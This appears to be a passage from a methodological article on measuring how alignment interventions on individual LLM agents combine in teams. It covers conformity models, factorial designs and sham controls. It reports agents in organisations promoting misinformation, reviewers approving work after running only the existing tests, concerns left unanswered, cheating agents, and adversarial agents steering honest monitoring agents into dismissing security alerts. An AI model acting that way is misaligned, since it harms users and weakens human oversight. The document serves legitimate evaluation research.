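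The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider who might be harmed. Agents that raised concerns got no reply, and other agents left them off later emails. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation while another wrote code that ranked it first. Misinformation made up 88% of that team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Shen and colleagues say that simple review-based remedies didn't close the gap, but they give no figures.

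A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, narrowed the gap on some tasks but not on others. The ethics scores in the table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Gap, Opus 4.1 | Gap, Opus 4.5 | Gain in single agents | Gain in organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consulting** | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.504 |
| **Sepsis** | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.171 |
| **News** | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.213 | 0.213 |

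Single-agent tests would have perfectly predicted the organisations' improvement on the news task but missed most of it on the other two, where single agents already scored well and had little room to improve. A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from single-agent scores, because the gap between single agents and organisations varies with the task and the model. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap because its single agents also scored low.

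Another part of the study comes closer to a test of composition, because it gave agents in the same organisation different prompts. Shen and colleagues built 90 consulting organisations in which between none and all of the agents had prompts encouraging them to ignore ethics. In every organisation that no other could beat on both ethics and business, either all of the agents had these prompts or none did. If both scores had changed in proportion to the number of agents with these prompts, some mixed organisations should also have been unbeaten. A few such agents apparently lower ethics more than they improve business, which hints that their effects don't simply add.

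### A forecast from ordinary operation

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, forecast how a group would respond to an attack before they ran it. Each group had 12 agents that monitored security alerts, all running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each run, the agents saw the same alert repeatedly and chose each time whether to escalate it to a person or dismiss it. Each round, the system drew 12 random pairs of agents. Neither agent in a pair saw the other's current choice, but each remembered its last five encounters.

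Magistrali and Shani told the agents in the prompt that matching their partner's choice earned 100 points and differing lost 50. This was an instruction to conform, so the results don't show how much the agents would have conformed without it.

Even before any attack, the behavior of isolated agents was a poor guide to the behavior of groups. Two borderline alerts differed only in whether one minor record was missing or had arrived late. Agents alone dismissed the first alert with probability 0.39 and the second with probability 0.34. In groups, the probability fell to about 0.26 for the first and rose to about 0.54 for the second.

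The forecast starts from a response function, g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its five remembered partners dismissed it. Magistrali and Shani estimated it from the logs of 12 runs, using only the rounds before any attack. Choices vary by chance, so some agents in those rounds remembered many dismissals and others few. For the alert with the missing record, g rose from 0.21 at d = 0 to 0.66 at d = 5.

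In the attack, k of the N = 12 agents become adversaries that always dismiss. If the honest agents dismiss at rate m, the chance that any one remembered choice is a dismissal is

φ = ((N − k)m + k) / N

With four adversaries and m = 0.65, that is (8 × 0.65 + 4)/12 = 0.77. The forecast then treats an agent's memory as five independent draws, each a dismissal with probability φ, and averages the response function over the possible counts:

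F(m; k) = sum over d from 0 to 5 of (probability of d dismissals in five draws) × g(d)

The formula F takes one dismissal rate and returns another. If honest agents dismiss at 0.60 and the formula returns 0.63, their memories will fill with more dismissals and the rate will climb. It stops climbing when the formula returns the same rate it was given. This fixed point, m* = F(m*; k), is the forecast.

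| Adversaries | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The forecasts are close, though partly by luck. Each measured value averages only four runs, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.017. Agents also dismissed more often than g(d) implied but remembered fewer dismissals than the independent draws implied, and these two errors partly cancelled. Magistrali and Shani had set a pass mark of 0.05, which a constant guess of 0.65 would also have met, though with an average error five times that of the forecasts.

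Magistrali and Shani estimated the response function from agents already working in a group. They also tried a simpler method, showing invented histories to an isolated agent, but for the same alert its forecast was 0.18 too high even with no adversaries present. They therefore predicted the behavior of a group under attack from that of a group not under attack. This is useful, but much easier than predicting a group's behavior from agents measured separately.

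The method was less accurate in other cases. With 24 and 48 agents, forecasts for attacked groups were too high by 0.025 to 0.033. For the alert with the missing record, six adversaries raised the dismissal rate to 0.60 near the end of a 30-round attack, while the forecast was 0.48. This error probably came from the response function's estimates for four and five remembered dismissals, which were based on only 97 and 11 decisions, respectively. The forecast implied that about two-thirds of memories under that attack would contain at least four dismissals. An alignment intervention can cause the same problem if it puts agents in situations that were rare in the logs.

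A count of dismissals also leaves out the reasons given for them. When three adversaries gave reasons for dismissing that alert, dismissals rose by 21 points if honest agents saw only each other's choices, but didn't rise at all if they also saw each other's reasons. When the adversaries gave no reasons, dismissals rose by 7 points and 1 point, respectively.

Simple addition would have predicted the effect of the number of adversaries about as well, so conformity doesn't have to produce a large interaction. In a separate set of runs, the dismissal rate was 53% with no adversaries, 61% with three and 69% with six, although the groups with three faced a shorter attack.

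### How conformity makes effects interact

A simple invented model shows where an interaction can come from. Suppose each agent's violation rate is a + bm, where a is its rate when nobody else breaks the rule, m is the group's average rate and b measures how strongly the agent follows the others. The group settles where m = a + bm, or

m = a / (1 − b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the rate is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. One intervention halves a in half of the agents, lowering the average a to 0.15. Another halves b in the remaining agents, lowering the average b to 0.45.

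| Treatment | Group's violation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Halve a in half of the agents | 0.375 |
| Halve b in the other half | 0.364 |
| Both | 0.273 |
| Additive forecast for both | 0.239 |

Together, the interventions reduce the violation rate by 3.4 percentage points less than the additive forecast predicts, even though no agent received both and neither intervention interferes with the other. Their effects multiply exactly because one changes the numerator of the rate and the other changes the denominator. The first leaves 75% of the baseline rate of 0.5 and the second leaves 72.7%, so the combined rate is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.727 = 0.273.

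Other pairs behave differently in the same group. Halving a in both halves gives 0.25, which is exactly the additive forecast. Halving b in both halves gives 0.286, which is worse than both the additive and multiplicative forecasts. No single scale makes all three pairs compose.

In this model, an agent tested alone sees no violations, so the test measures only a, which is 0.2. Halving a would cut the measured rate to 0.1, but halving b would not change it, so a developer relying on this test would discard the intervention that helps this group more. An intervention could even improve each agent alone and make the group worse. If a prompt lowers a to 0.15 but raises b to 0.75 in every agent, each agent's rate alone falls while the group's rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. That would fit Fukui's explanation of the Japanese results, though Fukui didn't measure a or b. To estimate b, a tester has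 to place the agent among planted colleagues that break the rule at different rates.

### Groups with two stable states

The group in that model always returns to the same rate because b is below 1. Magistrali and Shani's fitted curve has the same property, and their groups returned close to their old average after the attack. However, the 95% interval for the curve's steepness included values at which this return is not guaranteed. With stronger conformity, a group can have two stable states, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

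De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had groups of 50 agents choose between two opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. Let m now be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

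P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, β is the strength of conformity and h is the agent's own bias. The curve fitted almost all combinations of nine models and 100 opinion pairs. It allows two stable states when β is above 1 and the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is 0.27 at β = 2. A group in this region can get stuck on the opinion its members would have abandoned had they started evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues call that state misaligned, though the opinion pairs include pizza and pasta. More than 60% of pairs fell in the region for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

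Interactions can be very large when a group has two stable states. Take a large group with β = 2 and h = 0.2, where the first opinion is "follow the security rule". An agent that sees an even split follows the rule 69% of the time, but a group that starts with nearly everyone breaking the rule settles at 6% compliance. Raising h to 0.3 in either half of the agents increases compliance to only about 10%, so the additive forecast for treating everyone is below 15%. The formula gives 99%, because h is now above 0.27 and the low-compliance state no longer exists. If the group had started evenly split, it would have reached 99% with or without treatment, and the test would have shown no effect and no interaction. These numbers are invented, but the formula is the one that fitted the models.

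Sharp thresholds also make forecasting harder. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, ran groups of 20 agents on Claude Opus 4.8. A reward drew the agents towards one position on a line, and a bonus drew them towards a target position set by Qian. Qian was testing a law under which the average distance from the target changes smoothly with the two payments. Instead, the agents bunched together in all 72 runs. They moved to the target when the bonus exceeded the highest reward, and when the two were nearly equal, runs with identical settings ended in different places. Two increases in the bonus could therefore each have no effect alone but move the whole group when combined. However, the prompts stated the payoffs, and agents that maximise those payoffs would be expected to switch sharply at the break-even point. Interventions on honesty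 or caution may act more gradually.

A group with two stable states can still be predictable. De Marzo and colleagues used the fitted β and h to calculate how many stubborn agents it would take to tip a group from one state to the other, and the results closely matched the calculation. An additive forecast fails in such a group, but a forecast from the whole response curve can work if the tester knows the group's starting state.

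### What the separate test has to include

Magistrali and Shani's isolated agent was a poor predictor of the group, but other researchers have predicted groups well from agents they questioned one at a time. In the successful tests, they gave each agent the same information it would have in the group.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. Each agent is told how many accounts it follows and how many of them have already shared the post. The researchers prompted the model 200 times for each combination of these two numbers, using the network's own prompts. The model shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Forecasts based only on the fraction of contacts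 who had shared were wrong, while forecasts based on both numbers predicted how far posts spread and how many initial sharers were needed to set off a large cascade.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did the same for agents with a memory. Their agents meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same one of two words. The researchers recorded each model's choice probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters. Simulations built from these probabilities closely matched groups of live agents. Listing every possible input is feasible with two words and five encounters, but not for a reviewer that reads a whole program, which has far too many.

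Flint and colleagues also found that group size can reverse a result. A Llama agent choosing alone between the words "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word, and that size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words. De Marzo and colleagues found that the agents' own bias weakened in larger groups while conformity stayed the same or grew. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026) found that larger groups ended up mostly selfish in social dilemmas where agents copy successful strategies. An interaction measured in a pair may therefore differ in a group of ten, so the tester should measure it at the group size the developer plans to use.

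Forecasts from a group's average work best when all agents see the same thing. For a simple class of groups, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proves that such a forecast is exact in expectation if every agent perceives the same average, and that errors appear when their perceptions differ. In a software team, the planner, coder and reviewer see different things and do different jobs, so each would need its own response function.

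### Forecasts that depend on history

A response function can predict each decision well and still forecast a whole run poorly. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) distinguishes predicting recorded decisions from generating a sequence of them, because in a sequence one wrong prediction changes the situations agents face later. For example, if the forecast predicts that the coder will fix a hole in round one but the real coder would have left it, the forecast for the reviewer in round two starts from the wrong program.

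A group's behavior can also depend on past treatments. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept its new opinion even though no agent had any memory. Agents with memory can also carry an effect into a new task, as Vaid's did when they kept cheating. In either case, two groups with identical agents and current treatments can behave differently because of what happened earlier, so a function of the current treatments alone can't predict both.

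For the software team, a developer can still get a partial forecast without running the full team. The developer saves first drafts from each combination of treated and untreated planner and coder, then runs the reviewer on them with and without its steering vector. This predicts the first review well because the reviewer gets the same kind of drafts it would get from the live team. In later rounds, the coder responds to the reviewer's comments with drafts that aren't in the saved set, so the developer has to run the full team to measure those rounds.

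## Setting up controls and a full factorial experiment

Much of the work in a full factorial experiment comes before the first run. The experiment tests the whole team with every combination of the interventions. With the planner's prompt, the coder's adapter and the reviewer's steering vector each either present or absent, there are eight kinds of team.

### Factors and outcomes

Each factor should be one intervention on one role, and nothing else should change when the tester switches it on. If a single factor adds the security prompt to both the planner and the reviewer, the experiment measures only the combined effect of the two prompts and can't show whether the effect of either depends on the other. The same problem arises if the steered reviewer also runs on a newer model.

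*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) is an example of how easily factors get mixed. The study started from a 2 × 2 × 2 framework whose factors describe the whole group, such as whether authority is centralised and whether the agents cooperate or oppose each other. Its eight cells were the basis for 12 kinds of team. The top-ranked team had both a reviewer with a much harsher prompt and a designer told to throw out rejected sections instead of patching them. The ranking therefore doesn't show how much either prompt contributed, or whether the effect of each depended on the other.

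The tester also needs to measure outcomes for the agent, the group and the task. For the reviewer, the agent outcome could be the share of flawed drafts it approves. The group outcome could be the share of final programs with a security hole, and the task outcome could be the share that pass a hidden set of ordinary tests. Without the task outcome, a team that delivers an empty file would look perfectly secure. Before the runs, the tester should choose one outcome to decide the verdict and use the others to explain it.

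### Confirming that each intervention works

Each intervention has to work in its own agent before it goes into a team. Otherwise, a joint effect of zero could mean that the two interventions cancel each other out or that neither had any effect.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering vectors on four models and seven behaviours. Raj chose a layer using one set of examples, then looked for the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. Raj then froze both settings and tested the vector on new examples, with no second attempt if it failed.

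The effects on behaviour were almost the same on new examples, where the probability of the intended answer shifted by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the first examples. The limits on side effects held up less well. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 vectors passed both checks on new examples, though Raj notes that the check is strict for samples of this size. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Even with that limit, the vectors lowered scores by an average of 10 points on a maths benchmark that wasn't one of the three.

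Raj tuned the vectors on multiple-choice questions, and some failed in free text. Steering towards or away from sycophancy moved the answers in the intended direction. But steering in either direction on hallucination raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A tester should therefore check that the reviewer's vector works on written reviews of real drafts. Pinto found that the strength a vector needs can change between chat and agent work, which is another reason for this check.

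It is also worth checking that the software applies the intervention at all. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tested whether small code models could learn from their errors through prompts and adapters. One check was that switching the adapter off restored the base model's output byte for byte. A tester can also check that switching it on changes some outputs.

### Leaving room for a joint effect

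If the reviewer's vector alone cuts violations to 1%, the planner's prompt can remove at most one more percentage point, and the experiment will show an interaction mostly because the rate can't fall below zero. A similar problem occurs near 100%. A short pilot with the untreated and the fully treated team shows whether either team's violation rate is too close to 0% or 100%. As a rough guide, rates between 10% and 90% leave enough room.

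The tester can make room by lowering the strength of an intervention or by changing the tasks. Lowering the strength is fine while the developer is still choosing it. If the developer has already fixed the strength for release, harder tasks are better, because an interaction at half strength may differ from the one at full strength. İşcan selected 40 tasks near the limit of the model's ability, and the untreated model passed the public tests on 8 of them within four attempts. The drawback of harder tasks is that the result may not apply to easier ones. In either case, each intervention must have the same strength in every cell where it is on.

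### Sham steering vectors

An intervention affects an agent through more than its content. Any added vector disturbs the activations, any extra prompt lengthens the context, and any adapter changes the weights. A sham intervention has the same kind of side effects without the content.

The usual sham for a steering vector is a random vector of equal length (norm). Raj compared 109 vectors with such shams and found that the shams had almost no effect on average. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show that this comparison can be too easy a test, because two vectors of equal length may disturb the model by very different amounts, depending on their direction. They therefore adjusted the strength of each sham until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text about as much as the real vector did.

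A random sham vector is also almost always nearly at right angles to the real one. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed vector has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. Luo and colleagues compared random shams with two shams that use the structure of the model's activations. The real vector, which steered a model away from sycophancy, had an effect of 4.23 on their scale.

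| Sham (320 of each) | Effect exceeded by 5% of shams | Standard deviation of cosine with real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random direction** | 2.35 | 0.014 | 0% |
| **Random mix of the eight main activation directions** | 3.84 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| **Same example pairs, labels flipped at random** | 4.12 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

One random vector in twenty had more than half the effect of the real one, so it is safer to draw a new random vector for each run than to rely on a single one.

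The shams with flipped labels are harder to beat, partly because many of them contain the real vector. If every example pair gave the same difference, d, flipping some of the signs and averaging would give a smaller multiple of d, and scaling it back up would return either d or −d. Only four of these shams had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines, which takes one line of arithmetic. A tester who can run only a few shams could also pick ones with a cosine near zero before any team runs.

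Structured shams are still worth including. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal norm in two models.

In Llama, the real vector had an effect of 0.82 and the shams had effects of at most 0.09. In Qwen, the real vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random vector had an effect of 0.18, but three vectors for other tasks had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. A tester who used only the random sham would have concluded that the content of the Qwen vector mattered.

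### Sham prompts and adapters

A sham prompt should match the real one in length, position and layout. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) gave coding agents "skills", which are files of advice that go into every prompt. They compared each relevant skill with an irrelevant one within 5% of its length. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of web-development tasks solved within two attempts.

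| Model | Relevant skill | Irrelevant skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| **Qwen3 Coder 30B** | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| **GPT-5.1** | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Yang and Fan attribute the loss from the irrelevant skill to length. For Sonnet 4, length would then account for 3.3 of the 4.2 points. But an irrelevant skill is still a set of instructions, and advice about the wrong framework may distract an agent more than neutral text would.

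Neutral text did little in two other experiments. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), pasting in the default prompt twice changed a small model's score from 22.9 to 23.6, while new instructions of about the same total length raised it to 37.5. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) repeated either a simulated financial agent's instructions or a legal notice of equal length at every step. The agent's match with its intended persona was 66.5% with no repetition, 62.7% with the notice and 87.3% with the instructions. For the planner, a good sham would be a list with as many items as the security list but about something harmless, such as how to number the steps of a plan.

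The sham is a fair control only if it leaves the task intact. In İşcan's pilot, the sham prompt also removed the programming problem, which would have made almost any real prompt look good. İşcan corrected this before the main comparison, in which models given the corrected sham solved 12 of the 40 tasks and models given real information about their errors solved 10.

For an adapter, the sham is another adapter with the same rank, number of examples and training settings, trained on neutral data. The coder's sham could be trained on ordinary programs not selected for security. İşcan instead shuffled the training pairs, so that each task was paired with another task's errors. The real adapter solved 8 tasks, the same number as with no adapter, and the shuffled one solved 10. These differences are too small to rank the three, but they give no sign that the content helped.

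A sham adapter can itself harm a model's performance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes an adapter that lowered a model's accuracy by 9.4 points and an otherwise identical adapter with shuffled training signs that lowered it by 7.2. Without this control, the full 9.4-point drop would have looked like an effect of the content.

For a decision about release, "off" in the factorial should mean that the intervention is absent, because no developer would ship a sham. The tester can put the shams in a few extra cells. If the coder's adapter and the reviewer's vector interact, the tester needs only two more teams, one with a sham vector alone and one with the adapter and a sham vector. Comparing these with the untreated team and the team with only the adapter gives the interaction between the adapter and the sham. If that interaction is as large as the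 one between the adapter and the real vector, the vector's content probably isn't the cause.

### Solo generation

An agent in a team also writes more than an agent alone, and its own earlier text can change its behaviour. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, separated this effect from the influence of other agents. Groups of eight identical agents, each with a private briefing, discussed a budget for 30 rounds. The agents filled in a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the discussion. In a solo-generation control, each agent had the same briefing and number of model calls as in the group discussion, but wrote only to itself.

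Discussion increased the change in questionnaire answers by 0.92 in one scenario and 0.91 in the other, compared with the briefing alone. Solo generation increased it by 0.69 and 0.71. About three-quarters of the apparent effect of interaction therefore occurred without a partner, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant in either scenario.

In the software team, the matching control is a coder that revises its own program three times without a reviewer. If the coder's violation rate falls as much as it does with the steered reviewer, the extra revisions could explain the gain. The tester needs this control to claim that one agent influenced another, but not to estimate the interaction, because every cell of the factorial already contains a full team.

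### Positions, versions and graders

Roles such as planner and reviewer have fixed places in the process, but many other positions are arbitrary. If two coders share a program and the treated one always writes the first half, the effect of treatment can't be separated from the effect of going first. The tester should assign such positions at random in each run. The tester should also randomize the order of the runs, so that a slow server or a software update doesn't affect only one cell.

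Fixed model versions matter for the same reason. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their experiment on DeepSeek, the runs with discussion and the runs without it used different model names from the provider, and nobody had recorded the exact versions. Part of the difference between those runs could therefore come from the models. Running downloaded weights keeps the version fixed. With a commercial model, the tester can request a dated version and interleave the runs from all the cells.

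Graders shouldn't know which cell a program came from. Raj hid both the model and the steering from the automated judge. This takes more care in a team, because a plan full of security requirements reveals that the planner had its prompt. The judge should therefore see only the final program. Grading with automatic tests would be better still.

If a language model has to judge, the tester should first compare its scores with those of people. Luo and colleagues did this and found that their automatic judge wasn't accurate enough to support conclusions. Using more than one judge also helps. Kanamarlapudi and K used three, and the average benefit of having a different model review a design was similar under each, at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11 points on a five-point scale. They reported that the judges disagreed sharply about this benefit, but the disagreement appeared only after dividing by how much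 each judge's scores varied. The reviewing model was also used as one of the judges, which a tester should avoid.

### A worked example with three roles

Let A be the planner's prompt, B the coder's adapter and C the reviewer's steering vector. The outcome is the percentage of runs whose final program has a security hole. The rates below are invented and treated as exact for now, although real rates would have uncertainty.

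| Team | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 48% |
| **A** | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 36% |
| **B** | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 40% |
| **C** | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 20% |
| **A and B** | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 30% |
| **A and C** | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 16% |
| **B and C** | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 18% |
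| **A, B and C** | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 14% |

A plus under A, B or C means that the intervention is on. The signs in the other columns come from multiplying, so the AB column has a plus wherever the signs of A and B agree. To calculate the contrast for any column, add the rates with a plus, subtract the rates with a minus and divide by four. For A, that is

(36 + 30 + 16 + 14 − 48 − 40 − 20 − 18) / 4 = −7.5

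The planner's prompt lowers the rate by 12 points when nothing else is on, by 10 with the adapter, by 4 with the steering vector and by 4 with both. Its main effect is the average of these changes, −7.5 points. The same calculation gives −4.5 for B and −21.5 for C.

The contrast for a pair of interventions is half the difference in differences, averaged over the settings of the third intervention. For A and C, the difference in differences is 16 − 36 − 20 + 48 = 8 with the adapter off and 14 − 30 − 18 + 40 = 6 with it on. The average is 7, so the contrast is 3.5, which is also the result from the AC column. The contrast is 0.5 for AB and 2.5 for BC.

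The contrast is half the difference in differences because every column is treated the same way, which gives all seven contrasts equal precision. The tester has to state the equivalence margin and the result on the same scale. Otherwise, someone who compares the contrast of 3.5 with a margin of 5 points would accept the pair, even though the difference in differences of 7 is outside that margin.

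The ABC contrast is −0.5, a quarter of the three-way interaction defined earlier. That interaction is −2 points here, so the difference in differences for any pair of interventions is 2 points lower when the third is on.

Every intervention helps in every setting in this example, so no effect reverses. But the effects don't add. The separate reductions are 12, 8 and 28 points, which gives an additive forecast of 48 − 12 − 8 − 28 = 0% for the full team. The actual rate is 14%. The multiplicative forecast is much closer:

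48 × (36/48) × (40/48) × (20/48) = 12.5%

The positive interactions in percentage points are therefore mostly what one would expect if each intervention removed a fixed fraction of the remaining violations. The full team still has 1.5 percentage points more violations than one would expect in that case.

### What one-at-a-time tests would miss

A developer who tests one change at a time would run only the untreated team and the three teams with a single intervention. Based on these four runs, the planner's prompt would appear to be worth 12 points and the adapter 8. In a team that already has the other two interventions, the prompt is worth 4 points and the adapter only 2. If the adapter is expensive to maintain, the developer might reasonably drop it, but would see no reason to do so from the four runs alone.

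Removing one intervention at a time from the full team doesn't solve the problem. The removals raise the rate by 4, 2 and 16 points, or 22 in total, while all three interventions together lower it by 34. Both kinds of test measure real effects, but each measures them under only one setting of the other agents.

One-at-a-time tests don't even save runs. If the developer spreads 800 runs over the eight teams, each run counts towards all three main effects, so every effect compares 400 runs with 400 others. Splitting the same runs among the four teams of a one-at-a-time test leaves only 200 on each side of a comparison.

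Zhou and Chan (2026) give a real example in *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, although their factors were software settings instead of interventions on agents. They tested all 48 combinations of four output formats, three model families and two other settings, with 324 requests per combination. Formats that were highly reliable with the Gemini and OpenAI models led to many more errors with Llama. A developer who chose a format using Gemini and then switched to Llama could have ended up with a poor combination, even after testing both choices separately.

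Six roles would need 64 cells, so at that size testers usually run a chosen fraction of them.

### A published 2 × 2 × 2 experiment

*EO-Agents* comes closest to this design. Its pipeline ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every combination of three roles to propose research ideas that combine two NASA datasets. A filter rates pairs of datasets and sends 40 of them to a generator, which writes a hypothesis for each pair. A judge then scores the hypotheses from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability and novelty. The prompts stayed the same in all eight combinations, and the generator did not receive the filter's ratings.

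The four combinations of filter and generator produced 160 hypotheses. Both judges scored each one twice, once from the text alone and once with descriptions of the datasets, for 640 judgments. The choice of judge accounted for 25.1% of the variation in importance scores, while the choices of filter and generator together accounted for 0.34%. GPT-5.2 gave scores about 0.6 points higher than Claude. Whether the judge saw the descriptions was the largest factor in tractability scores, accounting for 15.8% of the variation.

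The judge matters so much partly because its scores are the outcome, so replacing it changes how the outcome is measured, whereas replacing the generator changes what is being measured. The same problem would arise in the software team if the tester steered the reviewer and then used the reviewer's approvals as the group's outcome. Using the same outside grader in all eight cells avoids this.

The experiment also leaves the question of composition open. The researchers planned to estimate two-way interactions, but the main results give only the share of variation for each factor separately. Certain filters and generators could still work well together even if the filter and generator each account for a small share. With the scores from all eight cells, readers could calculate this interaction directly using the sign table above.

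### Counting treated agents

When the agents in a group are interchangeable, the tester needs only one cell for each possible number of treated agents. Ten agents with the same model, role and instructions therefore need 11 cells instead of 1,024. In each run, the tester randomly picks which agents to treat, then compares the average outcomes across cells, Y(0) through Y(10).

In this design, the second difference takes the place of the difference in differences:

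Y(k + 2) − 2Y(k + 1) + Y(k)

The interaction contrast measures how much treating one agent changes the effect of treating another. With two interchangeable agents, Y₁₀ and Y₀₁ are equal, so the contrast is the ordinary difference in differences.

Here is an invented example with four coders that each write a quarter of a program.

| Treated coders | Violations | Change | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
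| 0 | 60% | | |
| 1 | 45% | −15 | |
| 2 | 34% | −11 | +4 |
| 3 | 27% | −7 | +4 |
| 4 | 24% | −3 | +4 |

If the effects were additive, every change would be −15 and the rate with four treated coders would be 0%. Each pair of treated coders adds 4 points to that additive forecast, and four coders form six pairs, so the rate is 24%. The second differences are constant because this example has only pairwise interactions. If they changed with the number of treated coders, there would be interactions among three or more coders.

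With two interventions, the tester needs to count how many agents receive each one. If each of ten agents can have the prompt, the steering vector or neither, there are 66 possible pairs of counts, compared with 59,049 ways to assign the interventions to specific agents. The tester can then measure whether adding one prompted agent helps less when one more of the other agents has the vector.

The number of treated agents is a good summary only if it doesn't matter which agents are treated. If the treated agents are chosen at random, the averages are still correct when agents differ, but they can hide particular pairs that clash, as in Fukui's experiment.

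### Choosing pairs from a catalogue

A company may have a catalogue of interventions and want to know which ones work well together in pairs of agents. Plant breeders face the same question when they cross many lines of maize to find the best hybrid. Their design, the diallel, crosses every line with every other and fits the model

y_ij = μ + g_i + g_j + s_ij

Here y_ij is the result for the pair of i and j, and μ is the average over all pairs. The term g_i is the general contribution of i, averaged over its partners. The term s_ij is the part specific to the pair, which remains after accounting for both general contributions.

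Suppose pairs of coders share a program, and each coder has one of four interventions. These violation rates are invented:

| Pair | Violations | Forecast without s | Specific part, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| **1 and 3** | 15% | 18% | −3 |
| **1 and 4** | 18% | 19% | −1 |
| **2 and 3** | 20% | 21% | −1 |
| **2 and 4** | 19% | 22% | −3 |
| **3 and 4** | 29% | 25% | +4 |

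The average is 20%, and the general contributions are −4, −1, +2 and +3 points. Interventions 1 and 2 are the best on average, so a developer who looked only at general contributions would combine them and expect a rate of 15%. The pair's actual rate is 19%, and the best pair is 1 and 3.

Four interventions are too few for this model. The specific parts for each intervention have to sum to zero, and with four interventions this forces the value for the pair 1 and 2 to equal the value for the pair 3 and 4. The data therefore can't show which pair is responsible for the +4. With six interventions there are 15 pairs, and the specific parts are much less constrained.

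The specific part, s, compares a pair with the other pairs in the catalogue, whereas the interaction in a factorial experiment, the difference in differences, compares it with untreated agents. If all the interventions in the catalogue overlapped equally, every s would be zero even though no pair was additive. The tester can calculate the difference in differences for every pair by including "no intervention" as a catalogue entry and running the pair in which neither agent has an intervention. If the two agents have different roles, such as coder and reviewer, the tester also has to run each pair with the interventions swapped, because an intervention may suit one role and not the other.

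### Randomising the treated share

With many groups, the tester can randomise the share of treated agents. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, describe a procedure in which the tester first randomly assigns each group a share, such as 0%, 20% or 60%, and then randomly picks that share of its members to treat. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) places this design between two more familiar ones. One treats the same share of every group, so the tester can't see the effect of changing the share. The other treats either all or none of each group's members, so an agent's own treatment always matches that of its partners.

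If groups differ in the share of agents treated, the tester can measure spillover by comparing untreated agents across groups, and the direct effect by comparing treated and untreated agents within groups that have the same share. To test whether two interventions compose, the tester can assign each group a share for each intervention and check whether the effect of one share depends on the other.

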